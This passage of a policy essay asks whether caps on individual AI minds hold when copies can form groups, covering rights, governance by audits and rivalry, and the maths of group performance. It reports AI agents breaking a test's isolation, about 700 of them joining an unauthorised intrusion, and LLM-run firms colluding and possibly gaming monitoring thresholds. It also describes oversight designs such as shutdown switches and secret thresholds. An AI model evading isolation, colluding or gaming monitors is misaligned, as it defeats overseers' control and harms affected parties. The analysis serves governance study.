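The size of these groups would depend on hardware. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky (2022) estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, gives a lower figure of millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

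These estimates don't carry over to emulations. Karnofsky's figure depends on training taking far more computing power than running the finished system, which leaves the developer with an enormous stock of computers. An emulation would come from a brain scan, and whoever made it might have no such stock. The cost of running emulations might also fall much more slowly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, or about a millionfold in a decade ($4^{10}$). Most of this comes from more efficient algorithms, and engineers may have much less freedom to simplify a program that has to reproduce a particular brain. Hardware alone improves by about 1.5 times a year, or only about 58 times in a decade ($1.5^{10}$). Groups of human-level AI systems could therefore become enormous while emulations were still expensive, and a group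 cap that covered only digital persons would miss them.

### Adapting rights to minds that can multiply

A ceiling on groups would restrict digital persons in ways that the law rarely restricts humans, for example by limiting how many copies they may make and whom they may work with. Bostrom and Shulman offer a precedent. They suggest, very tentatively, that freedom of speech, thought and reproduction will need adapting for AIs with superhuman abilities in those areas, much as campaign finance laws may restrict the speech of billionaires and corporations.

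The comparison suits a group cap because the law may limit both a billionaire, who is one person, and a corporation, which is many, based on how much influence they can buy. A digital person of ordinary intelligence could have a superhuman ability to reproduce, so a rule based on the same principle would apply to a group of copies even if every member was below the individual ceiling.

Elections are the clearest case. If someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, Bostrom and Shulman think society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. They would consider giving illegally mass-produced copies less political power than otherwise similar minds, so that nobody gains much by making them. They also suggest related copies might share rights and responsibilities. The law already holds people responsible for what they did decades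 earlier, and two recent copies may resemble each other more than a person resembles their much younger self.

Prison is a weak threat to copies who accept deletion, so Bostrom and Shulman suggest that penalties might instead target the group's goals or the people who created it. A superorganism with members in several countries could survive anything one government did to it, so national rules might not be enough.

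But none of these propositions limits how capable an organisation may become. Campaign finance law can limit what a billionaire spends on an election without limiting the billionaire's wealth. The analogy therefore supports limits on particular uses of power, such as votes or political spending, more directly than it supports a limit on intelligence.

Campaign finance law is also not a very reliable model. Bostrom and Shulman note that it assumes groups coordinate badly, and may need revision once they coordinate well. Kuipers complains that the US Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision freed corporations to spend their wealth on influencing voters. Legislators who wanted to cap the capability of organisations would face lobbying from the most capable ones.

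## The case for governing groups by rules and rivalry instead of caps

Some writers would cap neither individuals nor groups. Courts, contracts, auditors and competitors already keep large organisations in check, and nobody limits how much thinking a firm may do. The same methods could govern digital persons and any groups they form. A cap would hold back hospitals and research laboratories as well as would-be tyrants.

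### Intelligence as a property of groups

The broadest argument for this position comes from Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They argue against the idea of a "singularity", in which a single artificial mind improves itself until it outthinks everyone. They hold that human intelligence is already collective, and that each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new form of social organisation. They do not discuss digital persons.

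According to Evans and his co-authors, primate intelligence grew with the size of the social group. Language then let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let groups coordinate for longer than any one person could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what they did for the wider economy, but the system worked anyway. Evans and his co-authors expect the next leap to come from eight billion people dealing with hundreds of billions of AI agents. If they are right, a policy against one giant mind would target "a technology that may never exist".

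Researchers have also found something like a group inside single AI systems. Two reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, produced debates between different points of view. Nobody had trained them to do this, and strengthening the debate made their answers more accurate. If one system can reason as a small society, it is harder to say what a cap on individuals would apply to.

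The history is weaker evidence against an individual cap than it looks. Until now nobody could redesign a brain, so any fast improvement had to come from organisation, which tells us little about what will happen once somebody can. The primate example even points the other way, since the usual explanation is that life in larger groups favoured larger brains. If dangerous capability does come from groups, that could be a reason to cap them. To resist that conclusion, Evans and his co-authors need another way to control groups.

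### Roles, audits and penalties

Developers usually train an AI system by having people correct its answers, which Evans and colleagues compare to a parent correcting a child. They doubt that this can work for billions of agents and propose "institutional alignment" instead. Agents would fill roles with fixed duties, like those of judge, attorney and jury in a courtroom, which stay the same whoever fills them. Governments would also need AI auditors with values of their own, such as fairness or due process, so that no concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, regulated itself. A labour department's AI might check a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, while a court's AI checked the risk assessments of another branch of government.

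Written rules alone may not be enough. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), language models ran two competing firms that each sold the same two products. The firms could earn more by quietly splitting the market, each taking one product. Severe collusion occurred in 50 percent of 90 runs without rules, and in 44.4 percent when the models' instructions included a written ban. In a third set of runs, the rate dropped to 5.6 percent when a program monitored the public sales figures and responded to signs of collusion with warnings, then fines, and finally suspension from the market.

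The reasoning behind the penalties fits in one line. Punishment deters collusion if

$$pS \ge \Delta\pi,$$

where $p$ is the chance that evidence leads to punishment, $S$ is the expected cost of the punishment and $\Delta\pi$ is the extra profit from colluding. If colluding earns an extra $1 million and the chance of punishment is 10 percent, the punishment has to cost at least $10 million. Nobody has to make the firms less intelligent or better behaved.

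But the experiment made enforcement easy. All the evidence was public, and the program punished much the same patterns the researchers used to measure collusion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to game the program's fixed thresholds. A group planning a coup would hide the evidence, which lowers $p$, and if it won, it could abolish the court, which brings $S$ close to zero.

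Copies also weaken the separation of roles. If the judge, prosecutor and defence lawyer in a trial were all copies of one person, they might all have the same opinion. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, warns that agents built on the same model may share its errors, so their agreement proves little, and suggests drawing reviewers from different operators and model families. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) describes another safeguard, restricting the information each agent can see so that one has to check another's work. This may catch honest mistakes, but copies with the same values might guess what their counterparts would do without communicating.

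Copying also weakens reputation and punishment, so Törnberg would place responsibility on an identifiable human or organisation that operates the agent. That works for software with an owner, but a digital person would have no owner, so the law would have to hold the group of copies or their original responsible instead.

Groups can also make their own rules. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI security test found a way to communicate, although they were supposed to work in isolation. They divided up tasks and developed shared conventions, and about 700 of them joined an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Törnberg takes this as a reason to test institutions on populations of agents before relying on them, and has proposed such experiments.

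### Contracts between copies

Hanson has long argued that good law matters more than weak or like-minded neighbours. In *Prefer law to values*, he recalls that when he asked his students what kind of robots they would want in future, most wanted them stupid, short-lived and easy to kill, which amounts to a severe cap. Hanson replies that people forced to emigrate would look for useful trading partners, cheap goods and protection from theft and violence, not a country full of stupid and sickly people. The best machines to live with would therefore be as capable as possible while still obeying the law. Once machines far surpassed humans, people would be like retirees living on their savings, safe as long as the machines respected human property under the same law that kept the peace among themselves.

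In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson argues that contracts and property rights could govern copies of an emulation. Before making a copy, an emulation could agree that the copy will start life with certain resources and that its life will end when it can no longer pay for itself. An employer could then manage large numbers of copies without the devotion that holds a superorganism together. Copies would need property rights in any case, to protect them from theft or enslavement by other people's copies. Once courts enforce those rights, using the same courts within a group of copies adds little cost.

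This bargain is harsh, and Hanson compares it to the position of farmers who starved if their land did not feed them. But courts today do not enforce contracts to die, and a society that counted copies as persons might not start enforcing them. Contracts about pay, ownership and length of service would be much easier to accept.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, make the case for contracts more formally. They argue that AI systems that the law now treats as property face a prisoner's dilemma with their owners, in which each side does better by striking first, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. The rights to make contracts, own property and sue, which corporations already have, would let the two sides trade. Each trade would leave both slightly richer, so destroying a trading partner would mean giving up the gains from all later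 trades.

A simple formula shows what this depends on. Suppose trade is worth $v$ a year to the stronger side, and it values each year's trade at a fraction $\delta$ of the year before. Peace is then worth $v/(1-\delta)$ in total, and an attack that gains $W$ is a bad idea as long as

$$\frac{v}{1-\delta} > W.$$

With $\delta = 0.95$, peace is worth 20 years of trade. But $v$ may shrink as the weaker side has less to offer, and $W$ may grow as an attack takes fewer resources. Salib and Goldstein expect human labour to keep some value for longer than many people think, because even a side that is worse at everything can specialise in what it does least badly. They also say these rights are "not a panacea". A contract not to destroy each other would be worthless, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue for the breach.

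### Four layers of safeguards

Tomašev and colleagues, who proposed the patchwork AGI hypothesis, have the most detailed plan for governing groups of agents. They arrange their safeguards in four layers, hoping that if one fails, another will work. This can succeed only if the layers tend to fail for different reasons.

| Layer | One measure | Does it limit capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | An agent deposits a bond before a high-stakes task and loses it if an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence | No |
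| Safety of each agent | Authorised overseers can stop an agent, along with any work it has passed to others | Only when someone uses it |
| Monitoring | Software maps which agents work together and looks for a cluster that is turning into an "intelligence core" | No, but it could trigger a limit |
| Regulation | Authorities prevent any one group from building up an outsized share of computing power | Yes |

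The market layer also includes "dynamic capability caps". These would take effect if, for example, one group monopolised computing power, agents created new agents too quickly, or success rates on test tasks suddenly jumped. The system could then quarantine the agents and ration their resources. In an emergency, it could disable the tools agents use to modify themselves. This amounts to a cap on groups, although it does nothing until a group crosses a threshold.

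The limit on computing power is a different kind of cap, because it depends on how much everyone else has. If no group may hold more than 20 percent of the total, at least five groups must exist once all of it is in use. But if the total grows a thousandfold, so does the amount each group may hold. Someone who relies on rivalry can consistently support this rule, since its purpose is to preserve rivals. It would still fail if the five groups were secretly allied, or if copies of one person ran all of them.

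Tomašev and colleagues designed their plan for AI agents in a controlled market, and parts of it would be alarming if applied to persons. Quarantining a digital person would be detention without trial, and an official who could stop any agent at will could suspend someone's life. They also want some monitoring thresholds to be secret, because a clever agent would learn to stay just below a published one. Secret thresholds may suit financial audits, but a person can hardly be expected to obey a law the state keeps secret. Bonds, insurance and corporate liability would carry over to firms of digital persons much more easily.

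### When one group is far ahead

Rivalry protects people only while the rivals are roughly equal. *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk* (2023) quotes Hanson's forecast of "lawful capitalism", in which competition and law push companies to make AIs that behave well. He assumes that the best AIs in each field will have "many similarly able competitors". If one group became much more able than the others, the forecast would lose its main support.

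Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines how that might happen without a war. When two economies grow at the same constant rate, the ratio between them stays the same. But AI might let an economy turn its output into more workers, who produce more output, so that growth keeps speeding up. A simple model of this is

$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t},$$

where $Y_0$ is the economy's starting size and $k$ sets the pace. Suppose one economy starts out twice as large as another. By the time it has doubled, it is three times as large as its rival, and by the time it has grown tenfold, it is eleven times as large. Both follow the same rule, and the leader has done nothing illegal.

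Trade and copying make such a runaway harder. Countries that trade with each other grow as a bloc, so in this model a leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else combined. Those behind can also copy what the leader had to invent. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. A single company is less likely to do this, though Forethought still finds the possibility "strikingly plausible".

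A loyal copy group might be unusually good at keeping technology to itself. Competing firms sell their inventions abroad, and human employees leak secrets or take them to new jobs. A commenter on LessWrong's version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects leaks and spying to fall sharply once only AIs hold the important knowledge. The same could be true of a copy group whose members never want to leave. This is a serious problem for the case against caps, because the groups that most need rivals to check them might also be the most likely to outgrow those rivals.

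Rivalry between equals can also be dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that analysts since Thucydides have treated uneven growth, and the resulting shifts of power, as a cause of war. Rivals in an AI race might also automate decisions about nuclear weapons.

Hanson's doubts about large-scale loyalty address the worry about superorganisms, but not the worry about a country or company that leads through faster growth. Tomašev and colleagues respond to that case with limits on computing power, which are caps. Evans and his co-authors think a single giant mind is unlikely, but they don't explain how power would keep checking power if one group of minds outgrew the others.

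### Whether courts and auditors can keep up

Rules also fail if their enforcers cannot follow what a group is doing. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, says governments know little about advanced AI beyond what companies choose to tell them. Hadfield would make developers register their most advanced models and confidentially disclose their size, training data, safety tests and known risks. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, so the government could halt its use by suspending the registration. Private firms would also compete to provide regulatory services.

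A similar register for digital persons could record how many copies a group had and how much hardware they used. It would not reveal what the group was planning, or whether a proposed drug factory could also make weapons. Judging that takes expertise, which is why Evans and colleagues want capable AI auditors. They mock the alternative of financial regulators sending business graduates with spreadsheets to investigate AI-assisted traders.

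This is a good argument against capping everyone equally, since a cap would hold back auditors too. But even without caps, auditors may not keep pace with the most capable group. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that weaker AI systems might oversee stronger ones, and say that researchers need to study further how safe that is. Evans and his co-authors propose that auditors check one another, which guards against a corrupt auditor but not against a group that none of them can understand.

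Enforcement also creates a target for capture, because identity registers, payment systems and emergency switches need some central control. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, might seize these systems and use them against everyone else. They call for ways to keep the governors accountable and incorruptible, but do not say what those would be.

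## When many limited minds can equal one stronger mind

A group of capped minds needs its own cap or close supervision only if it can do what the individual cap forbids. The number of ordinary minds needed to match a better one depends on the task. It can be a hundred or several hundred million, and for some tasks no number is enough.

### Repeated attempts

A group can beat its members simply by having each of them attempt the same problem. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, use the psychologist Ivan Steiner's term "disjunctive" for tasks in which one member has to find the answer and the group has to recognise it. The group fails only if everyone fails. To get its chance of success, multiply together every member's chance of failing and subtract the result from one. If $n$ members try independently and each succeeds with probability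 $p$, this is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent with a thousand attempts and about 95 percent with 3,000. But if the chance per attempt is zero, adding more attempts doesn't help.

AISafety.info claims that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed in Einstein's place. That could be true even if a larger group might have found general relativity. If the physicists worked independently, the claim requires only that each had less than about a one in 14,000 chance of success. If each had a one in 20,000 chance, at least one of ten thousand physicists would succeed 39 percent of the time, and at least one of a hundred thousand would succeed more than 99 percent of the time.

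A mind's average success rate doesn't show how many problems its copies could solve together. Suppose a mind solves one problem in a thousand. If it has a one-in-a-thousand chance at every problem, a thousand copies will solve most of them. If it solves the same few problems every time and has no chance at the rest, a thousand copies will solve no more than one does. Fortuna and Bertalanič show that even when right answers can be recognised perfectly, a large team's success rate can't exceed the share of problems on which at least one member has some chance.

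Recognizing a right answer is often harder than producing one. If a group makes a thousand attempts, each with probability $p = 0.001$ of being right, a checker that passes every right answer and only one wrong answer in a hundred will pass about one right answer and ten wrong ones, and the group won't know which to use. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 AI models had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote picked it only 84.3 percent of the time. Human groups may have similar trouble, since *The more the merrier?* finds that large groups may not be preferable on complex problems where the right answer is hard to demonstrate.

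Groups do much better if they can check each step. Suppose a discovery requires ten insights in a row, and a mind has a 10 percent chance of each. The chance that one mind gets all ten in a single run is one in ten billion. But if fifty minds work on each insight and can confirm it before they move on, they will find each one 99.5 percent of the time, and all ten about 95 percent of the time. This is probably part of why research communities, which publish and test partial results, achieve so much more than their best members would alone.

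### The best idea in a group

Many tasks have no right answer, only better and worse ones. In his video on corporations, Robert Miles imagines a firm that asks everyone to propose a strategy and adopts the best one. He models the quality of a person's ideas as a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20.

As the group grows, its best idea improves, but more and more slowly. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula that works for groups of up to 100 million. Take the natural logarithm of the group's size, take the logarithm of that, multiply by 0.2069, add 0.942 and raise the result to the fourth power. This is how many standard deviations the best idea lies above the average, typically:

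$$E_n \approx (0.2069\,\ln\ln n + 0.942)^4.$$

The highest of a hundred people on a normally distributed trait is expected to be about 2.5 standard deviations above the population average. The figure is about 3.2 for a thousand people and 4.9 for a million. For ten billion people, more than are alive today, *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives about 6.4.

Miles's figures are too low. He reports averages of about 107 for two people, 125 for a hundred and 135 for a thousand. With the standard deviation of 20 he describes, they should be about 111, 150 and 165. Perhaps he ran his simulation with about half that spread. His point about diminishing returns still holds with the corrected figures, because going from a hundred people to a thousand adds only 15 points.

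For a cap, the more useful calculation is how many people it takes to match one better mind. If an uncapped mind's typical idea is three standard deviations above the human average, the best idea from about 450 people will equal it. If its typical idea is six standard deviations above, matching it takes about 600 million people. The uncapped mind can also have several ideas and keep the best, which puts it further ahead.

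Miles adds that a group will never have an idea that no human could have. This is true by definition but does not follow from his model. A normal curve has no upper limit, so a large enough group would produce an idea of any quality. Real minds may well have a limit, and for ideas beyond it the situation is the same as when $p$ is zero.

Miles is more persuasive when he argues that a firm's strategy can only be as good as its decision-makers can recognise. When the AI system AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, a commentator took one of its best moves for a mistake. If an employee of a Go-playing company had suggested that move, the company would almost certainly have rejected it. Miles accepts that judging an idea is often easier than having it, but spotting a bad rocket design on paper takes skills close to those needed to produce a good one, and testing the design by launching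 the rocket is expensive.

His model also assumes that people's ideas are independent, which he admits is wrong. This would be even less true of copies, who share an education and a set of favourite approaches. Suppose these shared factors account for three quarters of the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. The spread among the copies is then half as wide, so the best idea from a hundred copies is 1.25 standard deviations above average instead of 2.5. It would take about two million copies to match a hundred independent people.

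### Voting

A group that cannot check its answers can still vote on them. The French mathematician Condorcet published the first theorem about this in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it concerns a majority vote between two options and assumes that voters are competent and independent. A competent voter is right more often than wrong. To find the majority's chance of being right, add up the probabilities of every result in which more than half of the votes are correct:

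$$\sum_{k>n/2}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

If 101 independent voters are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. With more such voters, the majority's accuracy approaches 100 percent.

Copies would tend to make the same mistakes, which statisticians call correlated errors. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, model this by assuming that the voters sometimes all share a single judgement and otherwise vote independently. If they share a judgement half the time, the group of 101 is right 60 percent of the time when they share one and 98 percent of the time when they vote independently, or about 79 percent overall. Adding more copies can raise this to at most 80 percent.

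Even that may be optimistic, since it leaves half of the votes completely independent. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, assume instead that a common factor affects every vote to some degree. To find how accurate an unlimited number of voters would be, find the point on a standard bell curve that has one voter's accuracy $p$ below it. Then divide that point by the square root of the correlation $\rho$, and read off the share of the curve below the new point:

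$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right).$$

If voters are each right 60 percent of the time, with a correlation of 0.5 between them, a majority vote is right at most 64 percent of the time, however large the group. At a correlation of 1, the group is no more accurate than one voter. Li and Hai measured correlations of about 0.6 between AI models from different families and close to 1 between repeated runs of the same model.

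Voting can even make copies less accurate. If the original leans the wrong way on a question and each copy is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of 101 independent votes is right about 2 percent of the time. Fortuna and Bertalanič show that a large team of copies of one AI model ends up with whichever answer the model gives most often. Similarly, a vote among a million copies of one person would reveal what that person tends to think, which is useful only if the person tends to be right.

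Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) defend a weaker theorem for human crowds, because real voters don't judge independently. Under their more realistic assumptions, large crowds can be wrong but still do better than small ones.

### Whether variety can replace ability

A firm could reduce correlated errors by hiring different minds instead of copying one. In 2004, the social scientists Lu Hong and Scott Page went further and claimed to have proved that "diversity trumps ability". If they were right, a varied team of capped minds might beat a team of much better ones.

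Hong and Page's evidence included a simulation in which simple programs searched for the highest of 2,000 values arranged in a circle. Each program was one of the 6,840 possible ordered lists of three different step sizes between 1 and 20. It moved whenever one of its steps led to a higher value and stopped when none did. Hong and Page found that a group of ten random programs outperformed a group of the ten that did best alone, which they attributed to the best programs tending to be alike.

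They also proved a theorem that assumes every problem-solver sometimes gets stuck, someone in the pool can always make progress until the best answer is found, and one solver is better than all the others. *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), by the mathematician Abigail Thompson, argues that the theorem is wrong as published, because it overlooks ties between values, and trivial once corrected. In her example with six solvers, the varied group wins only because the assumptions guarantee it. Fifty solvers picked at random from unlimited copies of the six will almost certainly include all six types, and a group with all six always succeeds. The best fifty from 10,000 random draws will almost certainly all be copies of the single best solver, who sometimes gets stuck.

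Thompson points out that an employer could apply the theorem to hiring only by making many clones of each applicant. That is absurd for human staff, but an employer of digital persons could do it. Another of her objections still applies to digital persons. In the theorem, several copies of a solver do no better than one. Ten humans painting a house would probably divide up the walls, while ten copies of an algorithm would all paint the same wall. Copies of a digital person could also divide up the walls, so the theorem underrates groups of copies on this kind of work. It may be more accurate for a hard problem on which all the copies get stuck at the same point.

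When Thompson repeated the simulation, she got the same result as Hong and Page. But groups chosen to be as different as possible did worse than a typical random group, which suggests that randomness helped rather than diversity. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) argues that ability matters much more than diversity under realistic assumptions. The balance probably depends on the task. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, earlier research found that diversity matters more when a group estimates a quantity, and ability matters more when it works on hard technical or mathematical problems.

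The theorem is a poor guide to what capped minds could achieve, because it assumes that someone in the pool can always take the next step. If a problem has a step that no mind below the cap can take, a more varied pool of capped minds won't be able to take it either.

### Serial work

Numbers also fail to help with serial work, such as Miles's example of a simulation of a thousand seconds, where nobody can start on second 100 without the result for second 99. Most real tasks are partly serial. Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, shows how much a group can speed them up. Take the serial share of the work, add the remaining share divided by the number of workers, and divide one by the total:

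$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/n}.$$

If 5 percent of a task can't be divided among minds, 20 minds finish it about 10 times as fast as one mind, and a thousand minds finish it 19.6 times as fast. No group, however large, can finish it more than 20 times as fast. If such a task would take one mind a century, it would take any group of similar minds at least five years, but a single mind running 50 times faster would finish in two.

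Miles compares a firm to a computer disk sent through the post, which carries a lot of data but takes days to arrive. A dial-up connection carries very little data but starts delivering it almost at once. Amdahl's law limits how soon one project can finish, so it matters most in a race or an emergency. A firm with no deadline can run a thousand projects side by side, each at the ordinary pace.

Copies could get around part of the limit by guessing. If a step has two possible results, a separate team can prepare for each one before anyone knows which will occur. But preparing for every possible sequence of ten such steps takes 1,024 teams, and twenty steps takes more than a million.

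Some problems may also be solved better by people working one after another, even when they could work at the same time. Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020), in *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*, compared groups that pick the best of many separate solutions with chains in which each person builds on the previous person's solution. The better method depended on the solvers' skill and the problem's complexity.

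### Diminishing returns

Even when work divides well, larger groups usually get less out of each member, because people duplicate effort and spend time coordinating. Suppose a group's output grows with the square root of its size. Then a hundred copies produce ten times as much as one, so it takes a hundred copies to match a mind that is ten times as productive. If output instead grows as some other power $a$ of the group's size, the number of copies needed is the better mind's advantage $k$ raised to the power of one over $a$:

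$$n = k^{1/a}.$$

For a tenfold advantage, this gives about 18 copies if $a$ is 0.8 and 10,000 if it is 0.25. Small changes in how well a group coordinates therefore greatly change how many members it needs.

The square root is a realistic figure for some tasks. When people average independent estimates of a quantity, it takes a hundred estimates to make the random error ten times smaller. An error that all the estimates share does not shrink. Other groups reach a limit that no number of extra members can raise. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports debating teams of AI agents that, however large they grow, are worth less than two independent members.

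Hierarchies can also lose information. In a very large organisation, nobody can read every member's vote. Liu and colleagues therefore model a pyramid in which each manager reads a few votes, takes the majority and reports the result to a manager one level up. Some reports get garbled, and the votes a manager reads are sometimes all copies of a single judgement, as in the earlier example with 101 voters.

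What matters is how much each level changes a small advantage over guessing. Take the probability that the votes share one judgement, and add the probability that they are independent multiplied by the gain from an independent vote. Then multiply the total by how reliable the messages are:

$$\alpha = \gamma\,[\rho + (1-\rho)g].$$

Here $\gamma$ is the reliability of the messages, $\rho$ is the probability of a shared judgement, and $g$ is the gain, which is 1.875 when each manager reads five votes. If one message in ten arrives wrong, $\gamma$ is 0.8. With $\rho$ at 0.5, $\alpha$ is 1.15, so a small advantage grows by 15 percent at each level. With $\rho$ at 0.8, $\alpha$ is 0.94, so the advantage shrinks at each level until the top manager's decision is no more accurate than a coin toss. Liu and colleagues call this sudden switch from growth to collapse a phase transition.

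Even when adding levels improves accuracy, the benefit is modest. If $\alpha$ is 1.15 and the members at the bottom are right 51 percent of the time, ten levels and nearly ten million members bring the top manager to at most 54 percent. With unlimited levels, accuracy would level off at about 86 percent. These figures may be too high for a copy group, because in the model each manager's team makes its own mistakes, whereas copies of one person would share theirs across the whole organisation. But digital persons who could share thoughts directly might lose much less than 10 percent in transmission. Liu and colleagues tested the model only in simulations built on its own assumptions, and they expect that members might do better if they could send more than a yes or no.

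The model also compares a group to a single agent with the same computing budget. However it is organised, a majority-vote pyramid can amplify its members' small advantage no faster than the square root of their number. So if a single agent's advantage grows at least as fast as the square root of its computing power, a large budget is better used on one strong agent.

An individual cap changes this comparison because it removes the option of building the strong agent. Someone who wants the forbidden capability and has plenty of hardware may be willing to waste most of it on an inefficient group. Diminishing returns mean that getting around the cap takes more hardware, but it remains possible unless there is a true ceiling on what the group can do.

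### Tasks on which a group could escape the cap

Groups of capped minds are most likely to get around the cap when their members can do every part of the work and easily test the results. For example, an individual cap would barely slow a search for security holes in software, because thousands of copies can each take a different piece of code, any of them has some chance of finding a flaw, and a trial attack shows at once whether the flaw is real. It would also barely slow mass surveillance of the kind Shulman imagined, which is even easier to divide and doesn't require any of the watchers to be brilliant.

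A cap on individual intelligence would be much more effective against a military strategist who has to outthink an opponent in real time. Adding advisers cannot speed up each round of the decision, and a committee of capped minds may not recognise the winning plan when someone proposes it. The cap would probably also be much more effective at holding back a scientific theory that depends on a single idea too difficult for any capped mind to have or to follow.

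Weapons research falls in between. Capped scientists could divide up the calculations and check one another's work, but they would still have to build and test the weapon. Every failed test would take time that extra copies could not save, and might alert outsiders.

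## What human teams and groups of AI agents have achieved

The formulas for matching a better mind with many weaker ones depend on how well real groups work together. Researchers have measured this in human teams for decades, and more recently in groups of AI agents. AI groups are a closer guide to digital persons because their members are often copies of one model.

### Human groups on intelligence tests

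People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which psychologists summarise as a general intelligence factor. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) describes two studies that looked for a similar factor in groups. The researchers put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave them joint tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over scarce resources. In the first study, a single factor accounted for 43 percent of the variation among 40 groups. Groups that scored highly on this factor also played draughts better against a computer.

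The members' own intelligence seemed to matter surprisingly little. The group factor correlated at only 0.15 with their average intelligence and 0.19 with that of the smartest member. It was more closely related to how well members could read emotions from photographs of eyes and how evenly they shared the talking. If this held everywhere, a cap on individual intelligence would barely affect what teams could do.

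Other researchers have disputed the result. Bates and Gupta (2017), in *Smart Groups of Smart People*, ran three studies and found that individual IQ accounted for about 80 percent of the differences between groups. Credé and Howardson reanalysed the earlier data the same year and argued that it gave little support for a single group factor. But Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021) found the factor again when they pooled 22 studies covering 1,356 groups in *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups*. They concluded that the way a group worked together mattered more than its members' skill. Woolley co-wrote the paper, so it was not an entirely independent check.

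Neither side's evidence is much help in judging a cap, because these studies compare small groups with other small groups, all made up of people within the normal human range. None tested whether a group could match one person far more able than any of its members.

### Teams in science

Studies of scientific publishing have much larger samples, but they are observational. *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi, 2007) examined 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. The average science or engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Papers by teams received 1.7 times as many citations as single-author papers in 1955, and 2.1 times as many in 2000. Team papers were also 6.3 times as likely as single-author papers to reach a thousand citations.

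Some of this gap may come from selection, since able scientists attract collaborators and promising projects attract funding. The gap also shrinks or reverses when citations are divided by the number of authors. A team of four whose paper gets twice the citations of a solo paper has produced half as many per author. Similarly, a team of AI agents can look much better than a single agent until the single agent gets equal resources.

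Citation counts also don't show what kind of work a team did. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) tried to measure this in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology*, using more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They counted a paper as disruptive if later papers cited it but not the earlier work it built on, and as developing existing ideas if later papers cited both. As team size rose from one to 50, papers' disruptiveness fell by about 70 percentiles.

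This measure is crude, and large teams may simply take on projects that need many people, such as running a particle detector. But if team size itself causes part of this effect, a large group of capped minds would be better at extending existing ideas than at producing ones that change the field.

### Crowds against a chess champion

Chess gives the most direct human test of whether a large group can match a more able individual. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against "the World", a group of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. They had a day to vote on each move, with advice from four strong young players. Kasparov won after 62 moves. In 2025 about 143,000 people drew with Magnus Carlsen under a similar arrangement, in a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces and so makes memorised openings much less useful.

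The typical voter would have lost quickly to either champion, so both crowds played far above their average member's level, but they still didn't win. Voting also makes it hard to carry out a long plan, because the people who choose one move may have a different idea from those who choose the next. Nobody has tested whether the same tens of thousands of people could have beaten Kasparov if they had been better organised. But a chess program on a phone could beat him today, so on this task a better player is clearly a much easier solution than a larger crowd.

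### AI teams with equal computation

Researchers can give one AI agent the same resources as a whole team and compare the two, which is nearly impossible with humans. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of work. Each model worked alone or in one of four kinds of team, with at most four agents, which gave 260 combinations of model, task and team. The single agent could take as many steps as the whole team combined.

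The teams did best at financial analysis. Single agents succeeded 34.9 percent of the time and teams with a central coordinator 63.1 percent, a relative improvement of 80.8 percent. The work divides naturally, since one agent can study regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. The coordinator then combines their findings.

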